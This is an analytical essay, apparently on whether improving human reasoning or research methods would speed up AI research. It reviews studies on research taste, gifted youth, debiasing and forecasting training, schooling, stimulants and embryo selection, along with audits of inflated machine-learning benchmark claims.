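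The experts were also learning an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor rejected more than five of their descriptions per attempt, mostly for leaving something out, and rejections became 69% less common between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten. The rejections used no chip time, so they probably didn't affect the result much, but people who usually write their own code may do better when they can see it.

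The tasks are easier to judge than much real research. A Researcher can usually get a reliable score in under ten minutes, whereas someone trying to make models more honest, for example, first has to work out how to measure honesty. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models fell to 49% and 40% of their previous values. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, but the drop suggests that part of the models' apparent taste depends on being given an exact target.

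Researchers working on one chip also don't have to decide whether to scale an idea up. The largest gains of the past decade grew with scale, so making that decision well may matter more than running forty hours of small experiments well. A researcher could be excellent at one of these skills and mediocre at the other.

Finally, as with the mathematical results, a better model differs from a person who reasons better, because a careful person can copy Opus 5.5's habit of making good use of each experiment but not its reading speed. TasteVal shows that the choice of experiments can make a large difference with the hardware fixed, but not how much of that difference a human researcher could achieve through training or greater intelligence.

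### Can experts recognise a good proposal?

TasteVal doesn't cover choosing a problem, which comes before designing an experiment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a closely related skill, judging research proposals. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each set of three alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

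In a study by Baig and colleagues, different researchers' first judgments of which of two proposals was better agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 49% after discussion, but researchers' confidence became a better predictor of agreement. When a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion, people from the other discussion pair agreed with her 68% of the time, compared with 59% when she was strongly confident beforehand. Agreement reached 83% when she also scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, though fewer than 20 comparisons met that condition.

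The final benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which one researcher had a confident and clear preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did little or no better than chance. Several models match or beat the experts on TasteVal, but that benchmark rewards getting a good result, while TASTE rewards having the same preferences as a small group of people.

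Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Better reading would prevent most of these disagreements. In another 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Thinking harder might help there, but an experiment would often settle it. A further 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, which two good reasoners could disagree about indefinitely.

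Some researchers may still be better than others at choosing problems. The proposals had already passed several rounds of filtering, so many were probably of similar quality. Nobody carried them out, so the researchers' judgments could only be compared with each other, and someone who disagreed with everyone else could have had either exceptional or bad judgment. The ten people, most of them early in their careers, may also be unrepresentative.

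The result is still bad news for a laboratory that wants to benefit from good taste, because colleagues may be unable to tell which researchers have it and so give their choices no more weight than anyone else's. Waiting for results is more reliable but takes months or years. To get an answer sooner, *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations. Citations partly measure how useful other researchers found a paper, but they also depend on fashion and on how famous its authors are.

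### Gifted children and scientific careers

Evidence that more able people produce more science is much better in fields where researchers have followed them for decades. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people whose last appearance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils scored out of 42, was between 1981 and 2000. Among contestants from the same country and the same year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations in later life. The standard deviation of the scores was 11 points, a difference associated with about a third more publications and 60% more citations.

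These are large differences for a group whose members were all among the best young mathematicians in their country. Points scored on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points scored on the easy ones. This fits the idea that some discoveries are beyond most competent researchers. However, an Olympiad problem has a known solution and takes at most a few hours, while research can take years and lead nowhere.

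Agarwal and Gaule found that Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. But only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won the medal, so the figure depends on very few people. Mathematicians can also win no more than four medals every four years, however much they discover, and competition for so few prizes can turn a small advantage in ability into a much larger advantage in winning. The differences in publications and citations are smaller and probably more relevant to the speed of progress.

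At the same Olympiad score, contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications than those from high-income countries, and received 56% fewer citations. The gap in publications is about as large as the gap associated with a 13-point difference in Olympiad score. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't determine the cause, but it might be weaker universities, pressure to earn money or different interests. They estimate that total publications by Olympiad contestants would be about 10% higher, with no change in anyone's ability, if those from poorer countries published at the same rate as those from rich ones.

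The longest-running evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. It gives 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for pupils four or five years older, because ordinary school tests are too easy to separate very able children. In Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006), 30% of those who scored at least 500 on either part of the exam, roughly the top 1 in 200, later earned doctorates. So did 50% of those who scored at least 700, roughly the top 1 in 10,000. The rate for Americans in general was about 1%, counting degrees in medicine and law.

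*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on an exam before the age of 13 with 586 people who had been graduate students at leading American science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally likely to hold academic posts at the top 50 universities. The exam had therefore identified future academics about as well as the admissions committees of elite departments did ten years later. But the former graduate students were more likely to have a patent (27% versus 15%). Some of the gifted children had qualified through their verbal scores, and many chose careers in law, medicine or business rather than science.

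In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell report on two groups from a study of mathematically precocious people, four decades after the study began. Members of the two groups had produced 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles. Only 4.1% of the members had tenure at a major research university.

Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, divided children in the top 1% of mathematical ability into quarters. Twenty years later, the top quarter had significantly more patents, more doctorates in mathematics and science, and more tenured posts at leading universities than the bottom quarter. This gives little support to the common belief that intelligence stops mattering above some threshold, often put at an IQ of about 120. *Ability Differences Among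 People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports that, among people with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This suggests that high scorers don't do better only because their scores help them get into a good graduate school.

Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the wider literature and found little consistent evidence for a threshold. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between cognitive ability and scientific achievement was only 0.19, which would mean that ability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in achievement. The true figure is probably higher, because most of the studies relied on people's own reports of their achievements, but a good deal still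 depends on other things. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, followed 714 elite science graduate students for 25 years. According to Wai and Brown, those who became leaders in their fields were more focused on work and worked longer hours.

None of these studies raised anyone's ability and measured the effect. A child who does well on a hard exam at 12 may also have devoted parents, better teachers and a strong interest in the subject, and each of these could help her later career. Raising the intelligence of someone without that interest might make them better at another career, such as law, rather than at research.

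Studies of individuals also tend to exaggerate how much faster a field would advance with more people like its best researchers. If a gifted mathematician proves a theorem that someone else would have proved six months later, the whole theorem counts toward her output, but mathematics has it only six months sooner. She may even displace other mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule cite research on the talented Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to the United States after 1991 and crowded out some Americans because the number of academic posts was limited. The exaggeration is probably greater for AI than for mathematics, because AI researchers may have to wait for chips.

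### What the pay offers reveal

AI companies think individual researchers can be very valuable, and in 2025 they began offering some of them very large sums. That June, Sam Altman said that Meta was offering some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported the following month that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, after he turned down half as much. According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta's offer to another researcher could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed that description.

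Meta could have bought more than 8,000 advanced GPUs for $250 million, at around $30,000 each, but it apparently expected to gain more from one researcher. If Meta's managers judged correctly, AI companies probably need more than chips.

But an enormous salary doesn't imply an enormous effect on the pace of research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute for experiments (a made-up figure) and pays a researcher $62.5 million a year. She is worth her salary if she makes the company's use of that compute just over 0.6% more productive. No outsider would notice such a small change in the rate of progress. Her judgment is valuable because it affects how so much expensive compute is used, so salaries can rise tenfold as companies build more data centres, even if nobody reasons any better.

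The companies were paying for more than reasoning. Someone who has worked on a leading model knows which ideas failed at large scale, which a brilliant newcomer couldn't deduce. Hiring her also deprives a competitor of her work, may persuade her friends to follow, and reassures investors that the company is serious. Such knowledge was especially useful to Meta, which was trying to catch up after a disappointing model release that spring. Nobody can tell how much of a researcher's pay was for good judgment and how much was for knowing what a rival had tried.

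The offers are also predictions about how well a researcher will do. TASTE suggests that experts find it hard to judge a proposal in advance, and judging the researcher who will write the next fifty proposals may be no easier. A better test would compare the later results of teams that won a bidding contest for a researcher with those of teams that narrowly lost one. Even then, the winning teams might have done better because they had more chips.

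### Does individual intelligence limit science?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in a 2017 essay that individual intelligence is not what limits science. He was disputing the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design successively better ones until they far exceed human ability. If he is right, making human researchers more intelligent would also achieve less than one might expect.

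Chollet argued that most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could not have done modern physics. He wrote that above a certain level of intelligence, people are limited by their circumstances rather than their intelligence. He saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is likely to have more impact in her field than someone with an IQ of 130, and pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored in the 120s. He also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers for making more discoveries. Yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists and the resources they use have grown exponentially.

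The claim about IQ is the easiest to check, and it looks wrong over most of the range studied. If IQ scores follow the usual bell curve, the top 1 in 200 begins at about 139 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156. In the study of precocious youth, people above the higher cut-off did considerably better than those who passed only the lower one. Very few people reach 170, so there is hardly any direct evidence for that level, but nothing suggests that the benefits stop just before it. Feynman's score came from a school test, which may have been a poor measure of exceptional ability.

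Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to dismiss, and the philosopher Magnus Vinding has developed a version of it that doesn't depend on a threshold. He argues that people often conflate two meanings of "intelligence", an individual's cognitive abilities and the ability to achieve goals. Achieving goals, he says, also takes tools, materials, energy and the specialised work of many other people. People can do far more than they could a few thousand years ago, though their brains have changed very little. On this view, if only cognitive ability improved, the other inputs would soon limit progress.

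This resembles the economists' argument about chips, extended to the whole economy, and it has the same weakness. We can't tell how much an increase in one input would help just from knowing that many inputs matter. Growth with unchanged brains proves that better tools can increase what people achieve, but it doesn't show that better brains would have added little, since their effect was never tested.

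Soon after Chollet's essay appeared, Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee raised among people, with all their books and tools, still can't learn calculus, so the difference must lie in the brain. He also thought that comparisons between people are weak evidence of what a much better mind could do, since all human brains share the same basic design. He argued that the steady pace of science can't show what would happen if scientists' brains improved too, because scientists have so far improved almost everything they use except their brains.

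The chimpanzee argument refutes the strong claim that circumstances matter and brains don't, but it is less useful for estimating the effect of a feasible improvement in human reasoning. A researcher who takes a good course in experimental design, or who was selected as an embryo for a higher expected IQ, is still well within the human range. For changes of that size, Olympiad contestants are a better guide than chimpanzees. The differences among them are large enough to matter but far too small to replace the rest of civilisation.

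Studies of individuals can't show, even in principle, what would happen if everyone in a field reasoned better, because they compare a gifted person with her contemporaries while the books, software and colleagues around her stay the same. Some of the benefit would disappear because researchers would more often compete to make the same discoveries. But each researcher would also have better papers to read, better tools and more helpful criticism, so the group might gain more than the sum of its members' separate advantages. Chollet's own emphasis on civilisation gives a reason to expect this larger gain, since better thinkers would build a better civilisation.

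## Can human reasoning be improved enough, and soon enough?

Studies of gifted people compare researchers who already differ from one another, but speeding up AI research through better reasoning would mean improving the reasoning of today's researchers or bringing up future ones who reason better. Psychologists have tested training, schooling and drugs, and some people hope to achieve much more by selecting embryos. Even a large effect on a test would help only if the improvement lasted and carried over to research.

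### Training against biases

A researcher with confirmation bias looks for evidence that supports her hypothesis and overlooks evidence against it. If she believes that models learn better when they see easy examples first, she may repeat the runs that contradict this and accept the others without checking.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could reduce this bias and five others. About 480 people in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. The game led players into biased judgments, showed them how biased they had been, and gave them more practice. It also taught rules useful to any experimenter, such as changing only the suspected cause.

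In two experiments by Morewedge and colleagues, a training game reduced players' bias scores by 46% and 32%. Two or three months later, the scores were still 35% and 24% lower than at the start. A training video reduced bias by about a fifth, and that reduction also lasted. For confirmation bias alone, though, the game's effect shrank by nearly half within two months. Players also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the game hadn't covered, so they had learned more than the answers to particular puzzles. But the experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test before.

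People may also reason more carefully when they know that someone is testing them for bias, which makes an unannounced test more convincing. *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* describes one with 290 graduate students in professional programmes. As part of their studies, they solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Because of the timetable, some had debiasing training before the case and others after it. Those trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the worse solution, which fitted the hypothesis they were testing.

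Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that had adequately checked whether the effects of training to reduce cognitive biases lasted at least two weeks. Only one of these had also checked whether people made better decisions in a realistic setting outside the training. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

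One study suggests that training helps experts too, which matters because AI researchers already know a good deal about experiments and so might have less to learn than students. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute session to over half of one European country's national risk analysts. The analysts started with less confirmation bias than a group of master's students, even on questions outside their field, but the session helped both groups about equally. Both were still biased afterwards. Again, the study had no untrained group, and the second test came straight after the session.

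None of these studies measured research performance. A laboratory could do so fairly cheaply by training a random half of its researchers and comparing how much compute each half needed to reach the same results. In TasteVal, the people who made the best human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, the sort of habit a short course could teach.

### A one-hour course in forecasting

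Researchers have to predict what an experiment might show in order to choose it well, so training in prediction is closer to their work than a game about a missing neighbour. The evidence for such training is also better. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analyses four yearly forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence services sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a course lasting less than an hour and gave the others no training. Over the following months, both groups estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date.

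Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecaster's probabilities. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5. In the second year, when the course helped most, trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and untrained ones 0.39, an improvement of 12%. The improvement was 10% or 11% in the first year, depending on the version of the course, and 6% and 7% in the last two years.

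These gains are small. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of 56% would score about 0.39, and one who always gave it 59% would score about 0.34. But the course took less than an hour, and the trained group stayed ahead throughout each nine-month tournament. More intelligent people also tended to be more accurate, but after the first year there was no sign that they gained more or less from the course than others, so a laboratory that hires very able people might still benefit from training them.

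The part of the course most clearly associated with accuracy was the advice to start from a set of similar past cases. To predict whether a government will fall this year, for example, a forecaster should first find out how often such governments fall. A researcher could likewise ask how many of her laboratory's one-percent gains in small models also appeared in large ones. She would also get much faster feedback than the forecasters did, since a small training run can show within an hour that she was wrong. However, the course may help least with the most important ideas, because a really new method has few similar past cases.

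### Did skilled forecasters see AI progress coming?

If general forecasting skill were enough, the best forecasters should have predicted AI progress at least as well as specialists. A 2022 tournament with 169 participants provides a test. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled.

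Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved, and the specialists had given 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%.

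These four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because anyone who expected AI to improve slowly would have been wrong about all of them. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple forecast that recent trends would continue. So good forecasting habits don't replace knowledge of AI, although specialists who learned those habits might do better than either group.

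In the tournament, superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Specialists gave it a 9% chance.

### A four-day workshop

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit, has tried to improve people's thinking more broadly, with four-day workshops on reasoning, planning and motivation. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys, who worked for CFAR, compared participants' survey answers from shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later.

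Participants reported being happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work. The largest change, 0.45 standard deviations, was in how often they used effective approaches to projects, such as planning for obstacles. They said they found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Their incomes and working hours showed no detectable change.

The survey gives little evidence about whether the participants reasoned better. It included four tests of biases and reasoning errors, but three found no significant bias, so they couldn't detect an improvement. The fourth was a logic puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married, but most people say there isn't enough information. Before the workshop, 34% of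 participants got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be chance.

Even the positive results are hard to interpret, because CFAR had no comparison group. People may sign up for a workshop when their lives are going badly and then recover anyway. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but this time it didn't want to turn away willing participants for a year. Only 135 of the 196 people surveyed beforehand replied a year later, though the missing replies probably aren't the main problem. Keys kept contacting people from the two latest workshops until 88% had answered, and their average improvement was the same as in the whole sample.

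The reliance on self-reports is a more serious problem. Participants had spent four days hearing that it is wise to plan for obstacles, and Keys accepts that they may have learned which answer sounds good. Even if every reported change was real, a happier and better organised researcher may get more done without being any better at choosing experiments.

### More schooling

Schooling does raise intelligence test scores, and here the evidence is much stronger. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* describes a 2018 analysis by the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, which combined 142 estimates from studies of more than 600,000 people. Some of the studies compared children of nearly the same age who had different amounts of schooling because their birthdays fell on either side of the cut-off date for starting school. Others looked at reforms that forced pupils to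 stay longer. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* cites an estimate that each extra year there added 3.7 IQ points among more than 100,000 men.

The IQ gains from education get smaller at later stages. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) gives Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's averages as 5.2 IQ points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for an extra year of compulsory schooling and 1.2 for a year of higher education.

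Even 1.2 points a year is probably too high. No reform forces a random group of people to go to university, so researchers compare students with people who had similar test scores as children. A childhood score is an imperfect measure of how intelligent someone was at 18, so researchers who use this method count part of the advantage students already had as an effect of university. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected British data for this and for a crude adult test, the effect fell to 0.4 points a year. Most AI researchers have already spent many years in education, and another year would give them a fraction of a point while taking a year away from their research.

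More schooling could have a larger effect in countries where many children leave school early, because more people could then become researchers. But it would take more than a decade to affect AI, and higher test scores may partly reflect particular skills rather than better general reasoning.

### Stimulants

Drugs would at least work quickly. Some students and professionals take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the staff knew who was taking what.

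In each session, participants had to pack the most valuable load they could under a weight limit, choosing from items of different weights and values. These "knapsack" problems are a simplified version of the choice researchers face when they have more good experiments than their chips can run. On the drugs, participants tried harder but did slightly worse. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. They solved about half of the problems with or without drugs, but on the drugs their loads were worth slightly less on average, and each move achieved less.

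The people who had worked most efficiently on the placebo declined the most, and they tended to fall below average on the drugs. Bowman and colleagues think this happened because participants became less systematic. If the same is true of researchers, the drugs could harm the best ones most. But the study tested single doses on puzzles with a four-minute limit, and extra persistence might be more useful in a year-long project.

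Other trials have found small benefits for particular abilities. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot study of healthy men, found that methylphenidate improved memory after a day and caffeine improved sustained attention, while modafinil had no significant effect. Caffeine is unlikely to speed up AI research further, because it is already freely available to researchers.

### Selecting embryos

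Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. If the couple choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, their child will on average be more intelligent than a child from an embryo chosen at random.

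In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the predictable differences in IQ among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the embryo with the highest predicted IQ from ten would add an average of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

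This is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that the score captures roughly all of the genetic effects that simply add together. For a weaker predictor, the calculation becomes:

expected gain = i × 15 × √(R²/2)

In this formula, i is the expected advantage of the best embryo in standard deviations, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves R² because the genetic variance among embryos with the same parents is only about half that among unrelated people. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to an R² of 50%.

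In 2018 Savage and colleagues published a genetic study of about 270,000 people that explained roughly 5% of the variance in intelligence. With that predictor, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos is 15 × √0.025, or 2.37 points, and selecting the best of ten would yield an expected gain of about 3.6 points. The table shows the expected gain in IQ points for different numbers of embryos, both with this predictor and with one three times as good.

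| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 15% | R² = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 18.8 |

Better predictors help more than extra embryos. Tripling a predictor's R² adds more than going from ten embryos to a hundred, and few couples could produce a hundred. Some transfers also fail, and the couple then have to use their second-choice embryo.

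A polygenic score can also predict test results less well among siblings than in the general population. Parents who pass on variants associated with high test scores may also provide more books and better schools. The score's predictions then partly reflect these advantages, which all of a couple's embryos would share. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, took families' social and economic circumstances into account in a study of 6,567 children. A difference of one standard deviation in a polygenic score was associated with a difference of only about 0.1 standard deviations in test results. At that rate, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 1.6 IQ points. Polygenic scores also tend to predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original genetic studies.

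A small rise in average IQ produces a proportionally larger increase in the number of people with exceptionally high IQs. If a group's average rises by 3.6 points and its spread stays the same, the share above 145 roughly doubles, from about 1.3 in 1,000 to 2.9. But if only one child in a hundred comes from a selected embryo, the total number of people above 145 rises by little more than 1%, and few of them would go into AI research.

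Some people object to selection however well it works. When Benson-Tilsen argued for it in *New cause area*, several commenters replied that it would revive eugenics or lead people to look down on those whose parents hadn't used it. Another worried that selecting for intelligence would also select for mental disorders. Benson-Tilsen answered that intelligence has a slight positive genetic correlation with autism but that its genetic correlations with other conditions tend to be negative. He opposes coercion and wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone.

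He also hopes for a much stronger method than choosing among ten embryos. If scientists could turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could select embryos over several generations in the laboratory without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 65 IQ points. If the estimate is right, that would be enough to change the pace of research dramatically. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the range in which anyone has studied the effects of these genetic variants, and the stem cell methods still need work. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* also acknowledges that creativity, persistence and curiosity are probably harder to increase than intelligence, so selected children would have to acquire those traits by chance.

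### Implants and other methods for adults

An adult who became more intelligent could use the added intelligence at once. Brain implants have let some paralysed people move a cursor or communicate, but restoring a lost ability is very different from making a healthy researcher more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen knows of no way to make adults more intelligent that is feasible in the near term and that we have strong reason to expect to work.

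Benson-Tilsen thinks adult methods might take decades too. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people who are already alive, whereas someone testing a new implant or brain drug may wait a year to learn how it affected one volunteer. Animal tests are little help, since there is no good way to apply findings about animal intelligence to humans. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver anything to the brain on a large scale, and adult brains have lost much of the flexibility they had in childhood. Each tenfold increase in the number of an implant's electrodes could take several years. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably switch to adult methods if he had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

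### Would the help arrive in time?

Training is available now, but its effect is small. Suppose, as a guess, that a course made all research effort 10% more effective. If effort is tripling every year, as in the growth model discussed earlier, the course would put laboratories about one month ahead.

Embryo selection has the opposite problem, because a child selected today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher, as a commenter on *New cause area* points out. Benson-Tilsen agrees that selection is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he replies that nobody should be very confident that it will, and that late help can still be valuable.

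He supports this with a calculation about preventing a catastrophe, which is his reason for wanting more intelligent people. Suppose that in every year without AGI there is a 5% chance that it arrives, and that its arrival would be disastrous unless people had already found a way to make it safe. The chance of still being without AGI is 12.9% after 40 years and 7.7% after 50. Finding the solution in year 40 instead of year 50 therefore prevents disaster in about 5% of cases. If the chance of arrival is 10% a year, it prevents disaster in about 1% of cases.

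Under the same assumptions, the prospects for speeding up AGI are less encouraging. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is a 28% probability that it hasn't arrived after 25 years, when a child selected today might begin research. Suppose that selected researchers then doubled the yearly chance, which is a very generous assumption. The expected date of AGI would be 2.8 years earlier. With a 10% chance each year, the probability that they begin research before AGI arrives is only 7%, and the same doubling makes the expected date about four months earlier.

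It is probably wrong to assume a constant yearly chance of AGI, though, because each year without it would be evidence of how hard it is to build. If companies spend another 25 years and trillions of dollars without success, it becomes much more likely that AGI needs an idea most researchers could not come up with, and that is the case where exceptional intelligence would help most. But AGI might also be late because governments had restricted the work, and then more intelligent researchers would not necessarily speed it up.

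## Would better research methods speed up AI research?

Better experimental habits, such as tuning the old method as carefully as the new one, could help immediately. How much they would speed up AI research depends on how many reported advances are false and on the resources laboratories use to identify them.

### How a worthless method can win

Suppose a new training method and an existing one are equally good. With the right settings, either one produces models that average 70% on some test. Individual scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of one point because the models start from random values. The new method's inventor spends two weeks finding the right settings, then trains ten models and reports the best score. The best of ten is likely to be about 1.5 points above the average, so she reports about 71.5%.

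For the old method, she copies the settings from an earlier paper that used a smaller model. Those settings lower the method's score by two points, and she trains it only once, so it scores about 68%. Her paper reports an improvement of 3.5 points, of which two came from unequal tuning and 1.5 from a lucky run.

Repeating the runs removes only the luck. If she averages ten runs of each method, the new one still leads by about two points, and a significance test will strongly confirm the lead. The lead is real, but it comes from better settings, and the test can't show that the old method would have done as well if she had tuned it as carefully.

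Even with fair tuning, small gains are expensive to establish. Suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation between runs is σ, the number of runs she needs for each method is about

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

In her case, detecting a one-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a half-point gain takes 63. Reinforcement learning can be much noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a standard deviation of about five points between runs, at which detecting a two-point gain takes 99 runs of each method. The best experts in TasteVal began by measuring this kind of noise, but many published papers don't report it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, found evidence of repeated training in only 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents and related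 subjects.

### Older audits

In 2017 several new designs for language models had better published scores than the LSTM, then the standard design. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) applied the same automated tuning to the LSTM and two of its rivals. The table shows their perplexity on a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million adjustable values. Perplexity is roughly the number of likely candidates a model has for each next word, so lower is better.

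| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (found by automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 too large to be due to chance. They think the Recurrent Highway Network gained much less than the LSTM because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. Fair comparisons corrected the ranking of existing designs, but they didn't produce the transformer, which appeared that same summer and soon displaced all three.

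*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that accuracy in metric learning had hardly risen between 2006 and 2019, although many papers had reported improvements of more than 100% over a technique from 2006. Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, which is useful for tasks such as recognising faces. Musgrave and colleagues tuned 14 old and new methods equally and trained each ten times on three sets of photographs. On photographs of birds, the 2006 technique's top match was correct 68.1% of the time in one version of the test, slightly more often than any newer method's. On cars it scored 81.8% and the best newer method 85.5%, so there had been some progress.

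Some of the old technique's low scores apparently came from a 2016 paper whose code used only a tiny fraction of the available image comparisons. Later researchers cited those scores instead of running the old technique properly themselves, so the mistake made many other groups' methods look good.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in a single program. Most made no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in that same program. The researchers didn't tune the settings for each change, which may have hidden some improvements. When they did tune one design, the Universal Transformer, only 2 of 25 attempts beat their first result, and even the best did worse than the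 ordinary transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

Two of the minor changes that helped, SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, are now standard in large language models. Researchers have therefore kept some of the good ideas and ignored many of the bad ones, even though the original papers often made it hard to tell which were which.

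### Claims of faster training

An optimizer is the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's values after each batch of data. For years the usual choice was AdamW. The inventors of nine recent alternatives claimed theirs was at least twice as fast.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable values). On the smaller models, they varied each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped. After this tuning, the largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times. For models of 1.2 billion parameters, it fell to about 1.1 times, and the models trained with the new optimizers did no better on tests of ability than those trained with AdamW.

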